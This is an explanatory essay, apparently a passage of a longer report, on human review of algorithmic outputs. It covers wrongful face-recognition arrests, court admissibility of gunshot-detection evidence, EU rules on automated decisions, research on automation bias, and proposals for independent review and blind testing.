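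After the arrest, the Detroit department introduced a policy that requires three independent sign-offs before investigators use a match. But a good lookalike may fool all three people if they compare the same two photos. Williams's June 2024 settlement deals with this problem more directly by barring police from holding a line-up because of a face-recognition lead unless they also have independent, reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. They may not arrest anyone because of a match alone, or because of a match followed directly by a line-up. Police and prosecutors must tell the defense when they used the software, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

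Independent evidence can be simple. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was heavily pregnant, for a carjacking committed by a woman who was not visibly pregnant. Michigan Public counts at least three such wrongful arrests in the city.

Police elsewhere are still making this mistake. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation) on an accusation of exposing himself to a woman in Manhattan. According to a New York Times report that August, face-recognition software had listed him as a possible match, and the woman then picked his photo from a line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Detroit's rule would have required more evidence before the line-up, and the woman's description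 was already evidence against a match.

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at home in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. The broadcaster WDAY reported in March 2026 that a Fargo detective had compared a face-recognition result with Lipps's driver's license and social media photos, and written that her face, build and hair matched the suspect's. The detective's check looked only for the same resemblance that the software had already found. Lipps's bank records showed that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent more than five months in jail before the case ended on Christmas Eve.

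### How a judge decides what the jury hears

In the United States, evidence must be relevant, meaning that it makes a disputed fact more or less probable. This standard is easy to meet, but a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Whoever offers a recording must also authenticate it by showing that it is what they say it is. A SoundThinking employee can do this by explaining how the sensors record and store sound, and where and when they recorded a particular file, but this doesn't establish that the sound was a gunshot.

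An expert who testifies that the sound was a gunshot faces a stricter test. Under the *Frye* test, which comes from a 1923 decision, specialists in the field must generally accept the expert's method. New York and Illinois still use it. Federal courts and most states instead follow *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision under which the judge considers whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what standards control its use and how widely specialists accept it. Since December 2023, the federal rule has stated explicitly that the side offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

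A reviewer's judgment by ear is hard to justify under either test. SoundThinking's own staff are almost the only people who do this work, so their acceptance of the method means little under *Frye*. Under *Daubert*, courts consider a method's error rate, and nobody has published one for these reviewers based on blind tests with known sounds. The appeals court in the Godinez case held that the trial judge should have examined the method more closely, and a California appeals court reached a similar conclusion about ShotSpotter in *People v. Hardy* (2021).

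One way around the problem is to play the recording without an expert opinion, as in the civil trial that the Second Circuit upheld in the Simmons case. Jurors then do the gunshot reviewer's job themselves, without training and after both sides have told them what they ought to hear, which creates strong context bias.

Courts often don't apply these tests to face recognition, because prosecutors call the match a lead and rely on a witness's identification instead. The judge may then consider whether the line-up was unfair, but not whether the software is accurate. A New Jersey appeals court tried to correct this in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). New York police had matched Francisco Arteaga to a robber on security footage, and two witnesses later picked him out. The court ordered prosecutors to give the defense details of the software, including its error rates, because this information could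 help show that the police had the wrong man.

### Who can question the reviewer

The Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Human review may not make an alert easier to challenge under this right, even though a reviewer can testify and software can't. The Supreme Court has exempted statements whose main purpose is to deal with an ongoing emergency, such as a 911 call during an attack, and a live gunshot alert is a lot like such a call. The author of a forensic report prepared for trial, however, normally has to testify. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Court also limited the use of one expert to pass on an absent analyst's findings. A defendant is therefore more likely to face the engineer who wrote the report than the reviewer who first labeled the sound.

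Even if the reviewer does testify, a defense lawyer without the company's manuals, software and personnel files can only ask whether the reviewer is sure. The lawyer needs these to find out how sure the company told reviewers to be, what the software's confidence rating meant, how often sounds with that rating had turned out to be something else, and how this reviewer did on test sounds. A vendor can object that disclosing the materials would help its competitors.

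Competition is a legitimate concern because a rival could copy a good classifier. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in 2018 that courts should address it with protective orders, which let defense experts see the material but forbid them to share it, rather than withhold evidence from defendants. A New Jersey court took this approach to DNA software in *State v. Pickett* (2021). But source code would explain only part of a gunshot alert, because it doesn't show how a reviewer decided that a pop was a pistol shot. The defense would learn more from the reviewer's results on known sounds.

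Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score with a secret formula, partly because the judges still make the final decision. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a score from a program called COMPAS, and Loomis objected that the company wouldn't reveal how the program calculated it. The court upheld the sentence in 2016, saying that judges couldn't let the score decide a sentence but could consider it along with other factors if they received written warnings about its limits. The court assumed that judges can discount a score appropriately without knowing the formula, but the experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that.

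### Why leave the weight to the jury?

There is a reasonable case for letting juries hear imperfect evidence. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court called cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions the traditional ways to attack such evidence. Juries also hear the rest of the case. A doubtful recording may be useful alongside shell casings and witness testimony, and a judge who considers it on its own may undervalue it. Excluding such evidence can also hurt defendants. In the Michael Williams case in Chicago, the acoustic evidence arguably supported his account that the shot came from outside the car.

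Max disagrees and argues that ShotSpotter evidence should play no role in criminal cases until independent testing has established its error rates. That might be too strict for a recording that shows when several loud bangs occurred, which jurors can weigh sensibly, but it seems right for an employee's opinion that a single faint pop was a gunshot. Cross-examination works by bringing out weaknesses a witness knows about, and a reviewer who has never learned their own error rate can't reveal it.

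The jury argument also applies only to trials, and most American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas. A defendant offered a plea deal, as Silvon Simmons was when prosecutors proposed 15 years, has to guess how a jury would judge the recording. Someone whom police search and release, like Taki Allen, never gets a criminal trial.

### European rules that depend on a person

European law sets stricter rules for decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their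 side and contest the result. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organization could pay someone to click "approve." Official guidance tries to close it by requiring meaningful oversight from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal used this standard in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the software's signals, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown their qualifications.

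The EU Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, each company could say the other was responsible, and the customer would have no protection. By the same logic, a vendor couldn't escape the rule just by leaving the final decision to its customer.

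Override rates may help courts judge how strongly a bank relies on a score, despite the problems described earlier. Courts can use the ruling to decide when a person's involvement is too weak to avoid the rule, but not whether that person improves the decisions.

The Court also ruled on trade secrets in February 2025, after a phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had led to the result. If a credit agency claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which then weighs both sides' interests. An American defendant facing years in prison may have a weaker claim to see how a gunshot detection system works.

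### The EU's two-person check

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR by specifying what the person overseeing a system must be able to do. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, since even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial did worse with faulty advice.

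Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can do the most damage. The two-person check has the same weakness as Detroit's three sign-offs if both people compare the same photos.

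These rules don't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for high-risk uses such as biometric identification, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The high-risk list includes systems used to dispatch emergency services, so it could plausibly cover a gunshot detector used to send out patrol cars.

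### Does a required reviewer make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in a 2022 article that rules like these can do harm. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and made two main objections. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies ask, because they follow bad advice, overrule good advice and can't reliably tell the two apart. The second is that the promise of oversight makes flawed tools look acceptable, so agencies adopt software they would otherwise have had to defend. Green wants an agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. The agency would then need public approval before using it.

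The second objection has some support from the Loomis decision and from Sacramento, where staff counted human review as an advantage when they chose a gunshot detector. It is harder to show that the agencies would otherwise have rejected the tools, since they might have bought the same software and used it without review.

The best evidence against the first objection comes from Allegheny County, where call screeners often overruled faulty scores. Green could answer that the screeners had separate information and real authority, and that a policy requiring "a human" guarantees neither. That seems right, but it supports making the rules more specific rather than dropping the requirement. Requiring a person also gives people a rule they can enforce. Uber's drivers won partly because the law required more than a token check, and part of the lawsuit against Cigna was allowed to proceed because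 the insurer had promised that a doctor would evaluate claims.

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone," the operator takes the blame for a failure and the technology's reputation survives, even if the operator had little control. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of an Air France jet, in which the autopilot suddenly disconnected and left confused pilots to fly the plane. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on a design that had given them little practice at flying without the autopilot.

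Kenwood High School partly fits this description. Superintendent Myriam Rogers said the program "did what it was supposed to do," which was to send an alert for people to check, according to WMAR-2 News. Omnilert also said its system had worked as designed. That left the principal as the obvious person to blame, and the district responded mostly by retraining staff. But the inspector general also criticized how the notifications worked, and WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved. Overlooking a text message is a mistake, but the people who designed the procedure could have expected someone to make it eventually.

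One reply to Elish is that the nearest person sometimes deserves the blame. Reviewers have less reason to look carefully if they know nobody will hold them responsible, and experiments have found that people make fewer errors when they are accountable for accuracy. The law can also hold several parties responsible at once, as Allen's lawsuit tries to do by naming the vendor, the school board and the police.

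Blame can also fall on no one, not even the operator. The vendor can say that a person reviewed the alert, the school can say that it canceled the alert, and the police can say that they responded properly to the report they received. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that discussions of human oversight usually center on the professional using the system and neglect whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. Allen saw the picture only after the officers had searched him, and he told them that it looked like a bag of chips.

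## Measures that make review more independent

Several people had looked at the picture of Taki Allen's Doritos before officers searched him, so one more reviewer might not have helped. Most proposals for better review change what reviewers know when they decide, or what happens when they disagree, without changing the number of reviewers.

### Answering before the machine does

To protect reviewers from automation bias, an employer can have them record their own judgment before they see the machine's. A gunshot reviewer would play the clip, choose "gunfire" or "other," and only then see the software's label. Researchers call this step a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which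 use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some rounds, participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

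When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% when they had to take an extra step. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But 49% of people working without any AI found it, so the extra step undid a little less than half of the harm. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, the extra step made no difference to performance, and participants found the system more complex. The three versions of the extra step worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting.

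*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested the effect of having professionals answer before seeing the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Those who saw the AI's flags from the start accepted 71% of them, while those who first recorded their own diagnosis accepted 65%. Both groups spent about three minutes on each image. On the findings that radiologists disagree about least, those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The AI was more accurate overall than either group, so these radiologists might have done better by trusting it more. With only 19 participants, these small differences could be due to chance.

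Forcing steps don't always reduce bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which three such steps failed to reduce it among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Having reviewers answer before they see the software's answer leaves a record of what they thought before it could influence them, even if it doesn't make them more accurate. An ordinary override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer agreed with the software or gave in to it. With the first answers, a vendor could count how often reviewers changed their minds, and use test sounds to see whether they changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

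### Explanations and hidden ratings

A vendor could instead have the software explain its answer. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. If the software explained that a sound started sharply and faded quickly, a gunshot reviewer would still have to listen to the clip, because a nail gun fits the same description. A note that the same bang has come from the same construction site every weekday morning could help more, because the reviewer could check it in seconds.

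Hiding the software's confidence rating, as ShotSpotter says it has done since June 2022, costs almost nothing and adds no delay. But it may not help much if reviewers still see the label "gunfire." In one of the face-matching experiments described earlier, people did no better when shown only the software's decision than when shown the score. Hiding both the label and the rating until the reviewer has answered would avoid that problem.

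Hiding an AI's prediction only in doubtful cases can cause new mistakes. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. An AI estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some clinicians, the researchers hid all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed a message that the model "defers to you."

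| Clinicians' decisions on these conditions | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| Mostly wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% |
| Predictions hidden, with a message | 55% | 42% |

Clinicians gave fewer unnecessary treatments when the predictions were hidden, but they still missed as many needed ones as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, though they had all confirmed that it didn't mean that. A gunshot reviewer might likewise take a missing rating as a hint that the sound was harmless, so hiding the rating for every sound is safer.

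Hiding the software's answer permanently wastes information, because the software may detect something the reviewer misses. The system could show its answer after the reviewer has recorded theirs, and send cases of strong disagreement to a second reviewer who has seen neither answer.

### Houston's fake cases

Since 2015, the Houston Forensic Science Center has used planted cases, the test for rubber-stamping suggested earlier. The center is one of the largest crime laboratories in the United States. It replaced a laboratory responsible for what *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls "a notorious public failure of justice."

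*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program in which a laboratory's quality staff prepare mock evidence and submit it as if it came from a real case, in fields that include toxicology, DNA, fingerprints and firearms. The staff first studied how real evidence reaches each section, so that nothing about a submission would reveal that it was a test. From 2015 to 2018 they submitted 973 samples. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognized only 51 as tests.

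The secrecy matters because people may work more carefully when they know someone is testing them. Max cites two studies from the 1970s in which drug-testing laboratories missed more drugs in secret tests than in announced ones.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman et al., 2022) reports blind tests of Houston's firearms examiners, who judge whether the same gun fired different bullets or cartridge cases. The examiners made 570 determinations in 51 mock cases from December 2015 to June 2021, and none was unsatisfactory. This is encouraging, but it is still consistent with errors in up to about 6% of cases.

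The examiners also answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite answer. Some of these answers were probably right, since a damaged bullet may not carry enough marks to compare. But an examiner can avoid mistakes by declining to answer, so a laboratory should report inconclusive results alongside its error rate. Experts disagree about what the Houston data can prove. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, told Undark (2026) that comparing tests within one laboratory with national studies is "comparing apples to oranges."

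Blind testing requires fake evidence, which takes work to make. Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) gives goals of 13 blind cases a month in toxicology but only one in firearms. At one case a month, the laboratory needs years to measure a low error rate in firearms.

A gunshot detection company could do this much faster, because it only has to insert recordings. Suppose a reviewer hears 40 sounds an hour in an eight-hour shift, and 1% of them are planted gunshots. The reviewer then gets about three a shift, or 100 in about six weeks of full-time work. The system would have to intercept any planted shot the reviewer labeled as gunfire, so that police weren't sent to it. The planted shots could also make reviewers less likely to miss real ones, as frequent targets did in the visual-search experiments, though they might cause more false alarms.

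### Enough time, and a way to say "I don't know"

Reviewers also need a limit on how many alerts they handle. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which participants moved, on average, about halfway from their own first assessment toward the AI's, and further under time pressure.

A review center can calculate how many sounds a reviewer can handle from the time a careful decision takes. If an average sound takes 30 seconds and reviewers need a third of each hour for breaks and difficult sounds, one person can handle 80 an hour. The 691,392 Chicago sounds that Max cites for eleven months of 2021 come to about 86 an hour, so Chicago alone would need more than one reviewer in an average hour and several on a summer night. When more sounds arrive than reviewers can handle, the center can call in more staff or send alerts marked "unreviewed," so that officers don't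 think someone has checked them.

The form should also make approving and rejecting an output equally easy. In the earlier example, slow rejections meant that a reviewer with 14.4 seconds per case could reject at most 11%. If both decisions took 12 seconds, there would be no such limit. The reviewer could, for example, choose a reason from a short list for either decision, such as "clear burst of shots" or "sounds like an echo." Engineers would learn less from these reasons than from written ones, but they could ask for a written explanation of a random sample of decisions. Reviewers may start choosing the same reason every time, so the employer would still need planted errors to check their work.

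An "uncertain" option lets reviewers avoid giving a definite answer about a doubtful sound, but they may not use it if they can see the AI's answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 6% when they could consult it.

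Financial incentives changed this only a little. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. Among these participants, those without AI declined to answer 39% of the questions, and those with it declined 7%. Answering film trivia is very different from identifying gunfire, and the participants weren't experts. Still, the result is a good reason to let reviewers choose "uncertain" before the software's answer appears.

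The "uncertain" option also needs a rule for what happens after a reviewer chooses it, such as Sacramento's "probable gunfire" alerts. Without one, reviewers may use "uncertain" to leave every hard decision to the dispatcher. The employer can also use planted sounds to detect this, by counting how often each reviewer chooses "uncertain" for sounds that most colleagues classify correctly.

### Keeping the police theory out of re-analysis

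Linear sequential unmasking is a forensic procedure designed to guard against context bias. Analysts examine the evidence and record a finding before they learn about the suspect or the theory of the case. They then receive other relevant information in a planned order, starting with the most objective and least suggestive. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's handwriting.

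Itiel Dror, who co-wrote the fingerprint experiments on context bias, recommends this procedure in *Biased and Biasing* (2025). He notes that the FBI's laboratory moved toward a similar approach partly because an official investigation had found circular reasoning in the Mayfield case, where examiners let features of Mayfield's print influence what they saw in the print from Madrid.

For gunshot audio, the procedure would require a coordinator between the police and the engineer. If a detective asks whether there was another shot before the four already on record, the coordinator gives the engineer two minutes of audio and asks for a list of every gunshot-like sound, with a confidence level for each. The engineer submits the list before learning how many shots anyone expects. Afterward, the coordinator can pass on facts the engineer needs, such as where the police found casings. The engineer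 may then change the list, but both versions go into the report.

Even a request to review two minutes of audio suggests to the engineer that something happened in them. The coordinator can weaken this hint by mixing in audio recorded by the same microphones at times when nobody reported gunfire. If the engineer finds a "gunshot" in ten of 100 of these recordings, the court has a rough idea of how often the method leads to a false finding of gunfire. The engineer would spend more time on each case, but the company says such requests are rare.

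No experiment has shown how much recording an answer before seeing the AI's would improve gunshot analysis. There is some indirect evidence in *Who Goes First?*, where radiologists who had recorded a diagnosis changed it on only 5% of the findings where the AI disagreed. Answering first seems to make people less likely to be swayed by later suggestions, but it could also make an engineer stick with a wrong answer after good evidence arrives.

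A second engineer can provide another check if they don't know about the request or the first engineer's result. In breast screening, for example, two radiologists typically read each mammogram independently, and the program has a procedure for settling disagreements, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each engineer hears a real extra shot 80% of the time and a nonexistent one 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated and the report confirms a shot only when both hear it, it will confirm 64% of real shots and 1% of nonexistent ones. A jury that started at even odds could then be about 98% sure that a confirmed shot was real, compared with 79% when one engineer listened up to three times and stopped at the first positive result. If the engineers' errors are partly related (a correlation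 of 0.5), the 98% falls to 93%.

However, the two engineers would fail to confirm 36% of real extra shots if their errors are unrelated, so when they disagree, the report should say that rather than that there was no shot.

### Keeping the first version

Nobody can tell whether a finding changed, or why, unless someone keeps the original. California applied this principle to police reports in SB 524, a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026. When an officer uses AI to write a report, the police agency must keep the first AI draft as long as it keeps the official report. It must also record who used the AI and which audio or video the draft came from. The report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign the report to verify its facts.

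A defense lawyer who gets both versions can see whether the officer corrected the draft or only signed it. The law makes a careless signature easier to discover, though it doesn't make officers read more carefully. A similar rule for gunshot alerts, which the law doesn't cover, would be simple to write. It would require the company to keep the software's first label and rating, the reviewer's first decision, and every later version, with the name of the person who changed it, the time, and any request that led to the change.

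Keeping the surrounding audio is harder, because the 30-hour limit partly protects people whose conversations the sensors might record. In Simmons's case, the audio was gone before the defense lawyers could use it. A compromise would be to save the ten minutes before and the ten minutes after any alert if police find a victim or casings or request a re-analysis, and to release the audio only by court order. Waiting for an arrest before saving it would be too late in many cases, including Michael Williams's.

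The defense also needs access to the records the company keeps. Max writes that SoundThinking has argued in court against revealing its reviewers' identities and qualifications, and that a judge held the company in contempt for refusing to disclose information. In the Williams case, public defenders told the Associated Press they had sent several subpoenas for manuals and scientific protocols and received only the 19-page operations document. The company says its other training materials are trade secrets, but courts can address that concern by limiting who may see them.

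Defendants should be able to request a re-analysis on the same terms as the police. The coordinator should not tell the engineer which side asked, to protect against the bias toward the hiring side shown in Murrie's experiment.

### Changing what the vendor is paid for

Chicago's 2018 contract, like New York's and Sacramento's, penalized missed shootings but not false alerts, according to Max. A city could add a penalty for false alerts, but it can't rely on police reports to count them, because officers often can't tell what made a sound. Planting sounds whose sources are known would give a fairer count.

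A city can use the size of the penalties to show the vendor which threshold it wants. If the company pays $950 for each planted shot its reviewers dismiss and $50 for each planted firecracker they pass, it saves money by passing any sound with more than a 5% chance of being gunfire. A city that worried more about false alerts could set the two penalties closer together. Residents could also see the penalties in the contract and object to them.

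Someone other than the vendor should choose the test sounds and publish the results. Max also wants the whole system tested in each place where police use it, because echoes differ between neighborhoods. The testers would publish their plan beforehand, so that nobody could drop an unfavorable result without anyone noticing. They would measure whether a reviewer gives the same answer when hearing a sound twice, and whether different reviewers agree. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* makes a similar case for blind testing of forensic methods, to show courts how reliable those methods are.

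Live tests are expensive, and residents may object to gunfire on their street. Testing the reviewers with recordings is much cheaper, but it can't measure how many shots the sensors miss.

Cities could also stop using reviewers paid by the vendor. Staffing one reviewer's desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which means at least five full-time employees once vacations are included. Small cities would be paying reviewers to wait for sounds to review, so several would probably have to share a center. The center's funding shouldn't depend on how many alerts it sends.

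Moving review from the vendor to a separate center would remove the vendor's commercial interest, but police departments would still be the center's customers. If the departments could fire reviewers for missing a shooting, much of the old pressure would remain. It would be better to put the center under a body that doesn't answer to the police, as Houston did with its crime laboratory. The new reviewers would also need training and practice, which the local dispatchers who did this job before 2011 may have lacked.

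### One bang at 11:40 p.m.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person can stop a single output, from slower oversight, in which people look for patterns and change the system. Gunshot alerts need both, and most measures against steering are of the slower kind.

Suppose microphones pick up a bang. A reviewer hears the clip without seeing the software's label or rating and chooses "gunfire," "uncertain" or "other." The software's answer then appears. If the reviewer and the software strongly disagree, a second reviewer hears the clip without seeing either answer. If the reviewers can't settle the disagreement within 60 seconds of the bang, the police get an alert marked "uncertain."

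The reviewer doesn't need to know about 911 calls. The dispatcher can consider them alongside the reviewer's answer when deciding whether police should respond. If the reviewer has already relied on a call, the dispatcher may count it twice. Sometimes a call would have helped the reviewer identify a faint sound, but the dispatcher can still send a car.

The next morning, a detective asks for a re-analysis. The coordinator saves the audio and gives two engineers the same two minutes of it, mixed with recordings from quiet nights. Each engineer makes a list before learning what the detective wants to know. The final report includes both lists, any later changes and the results for the quiet nights. This may take several hours of an engineer's time, and a company could reasonably charge for it.

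In the following months, the vendor and the city check how reviewers classified the planted sounds. If reviewers keep labeling nail guns as gunfire, the vendor can retrain them. If they catch easy errors but miss muffled shots, more training may not help, and the city may need better microphones or a different label for those sounds.

### Could caution cost lives?

A serious objection to these measures is that someone may bleed to death because reviewers hesitated or dismissed a doubtful sound that was a real shot. Many of the measures don't create this risk. Hiding the rating, logging changes and planting test sounds take little or no time from the reviewer in that first minute, and they don't require a stricter threshold. A city can have independent reviewers who still pass every sound with at least a 5% chance of being gunfire.

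A second reviewer adds time, perhaps 20 seconds for a disputed sound. The system could avoid the delay by alerting the police immediately and correcting the alert later, but corrections can be missed, as when the principal at Kenwood High School overlooked a cancellation. Warning only the dispatcher at first would be safer, and the dispatcher could decide whether to send a car before the second reviewer finishes.

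A stricter threshold involves a trade-off. In the earlier example, replacing the lenient reviewer with the strict one avoids 950 false alerts but misses 20 more shots. Suppose one shot in 25 hits someone, and in a quarter of those cases nobody calls 911. The change then leaves an average of 0.2 victims without help, or one for every 4,750 false alerts avoided. New York's officers spent an average of 20 minutes on each unfounded alert, so responding to 4,750 of them would take about 1,600 hours.

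Many people would accept 1,600 hours of police time to reach one wounded person sooner, but false alerts can also lead to deaths if they keep officers from other emergencies or cause officers to shoot someone holding a phone. Nobody has good estimates of these risks, and they probably differ from city to city. A city that is unsure of its own risks can keep a low threshold for sending a car and tell the officers how doubtful the alert is.

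The objection doesn't apply to re-analysis, since an engineer who spends another hour on a recording the next day isn't delaying an ambulance.
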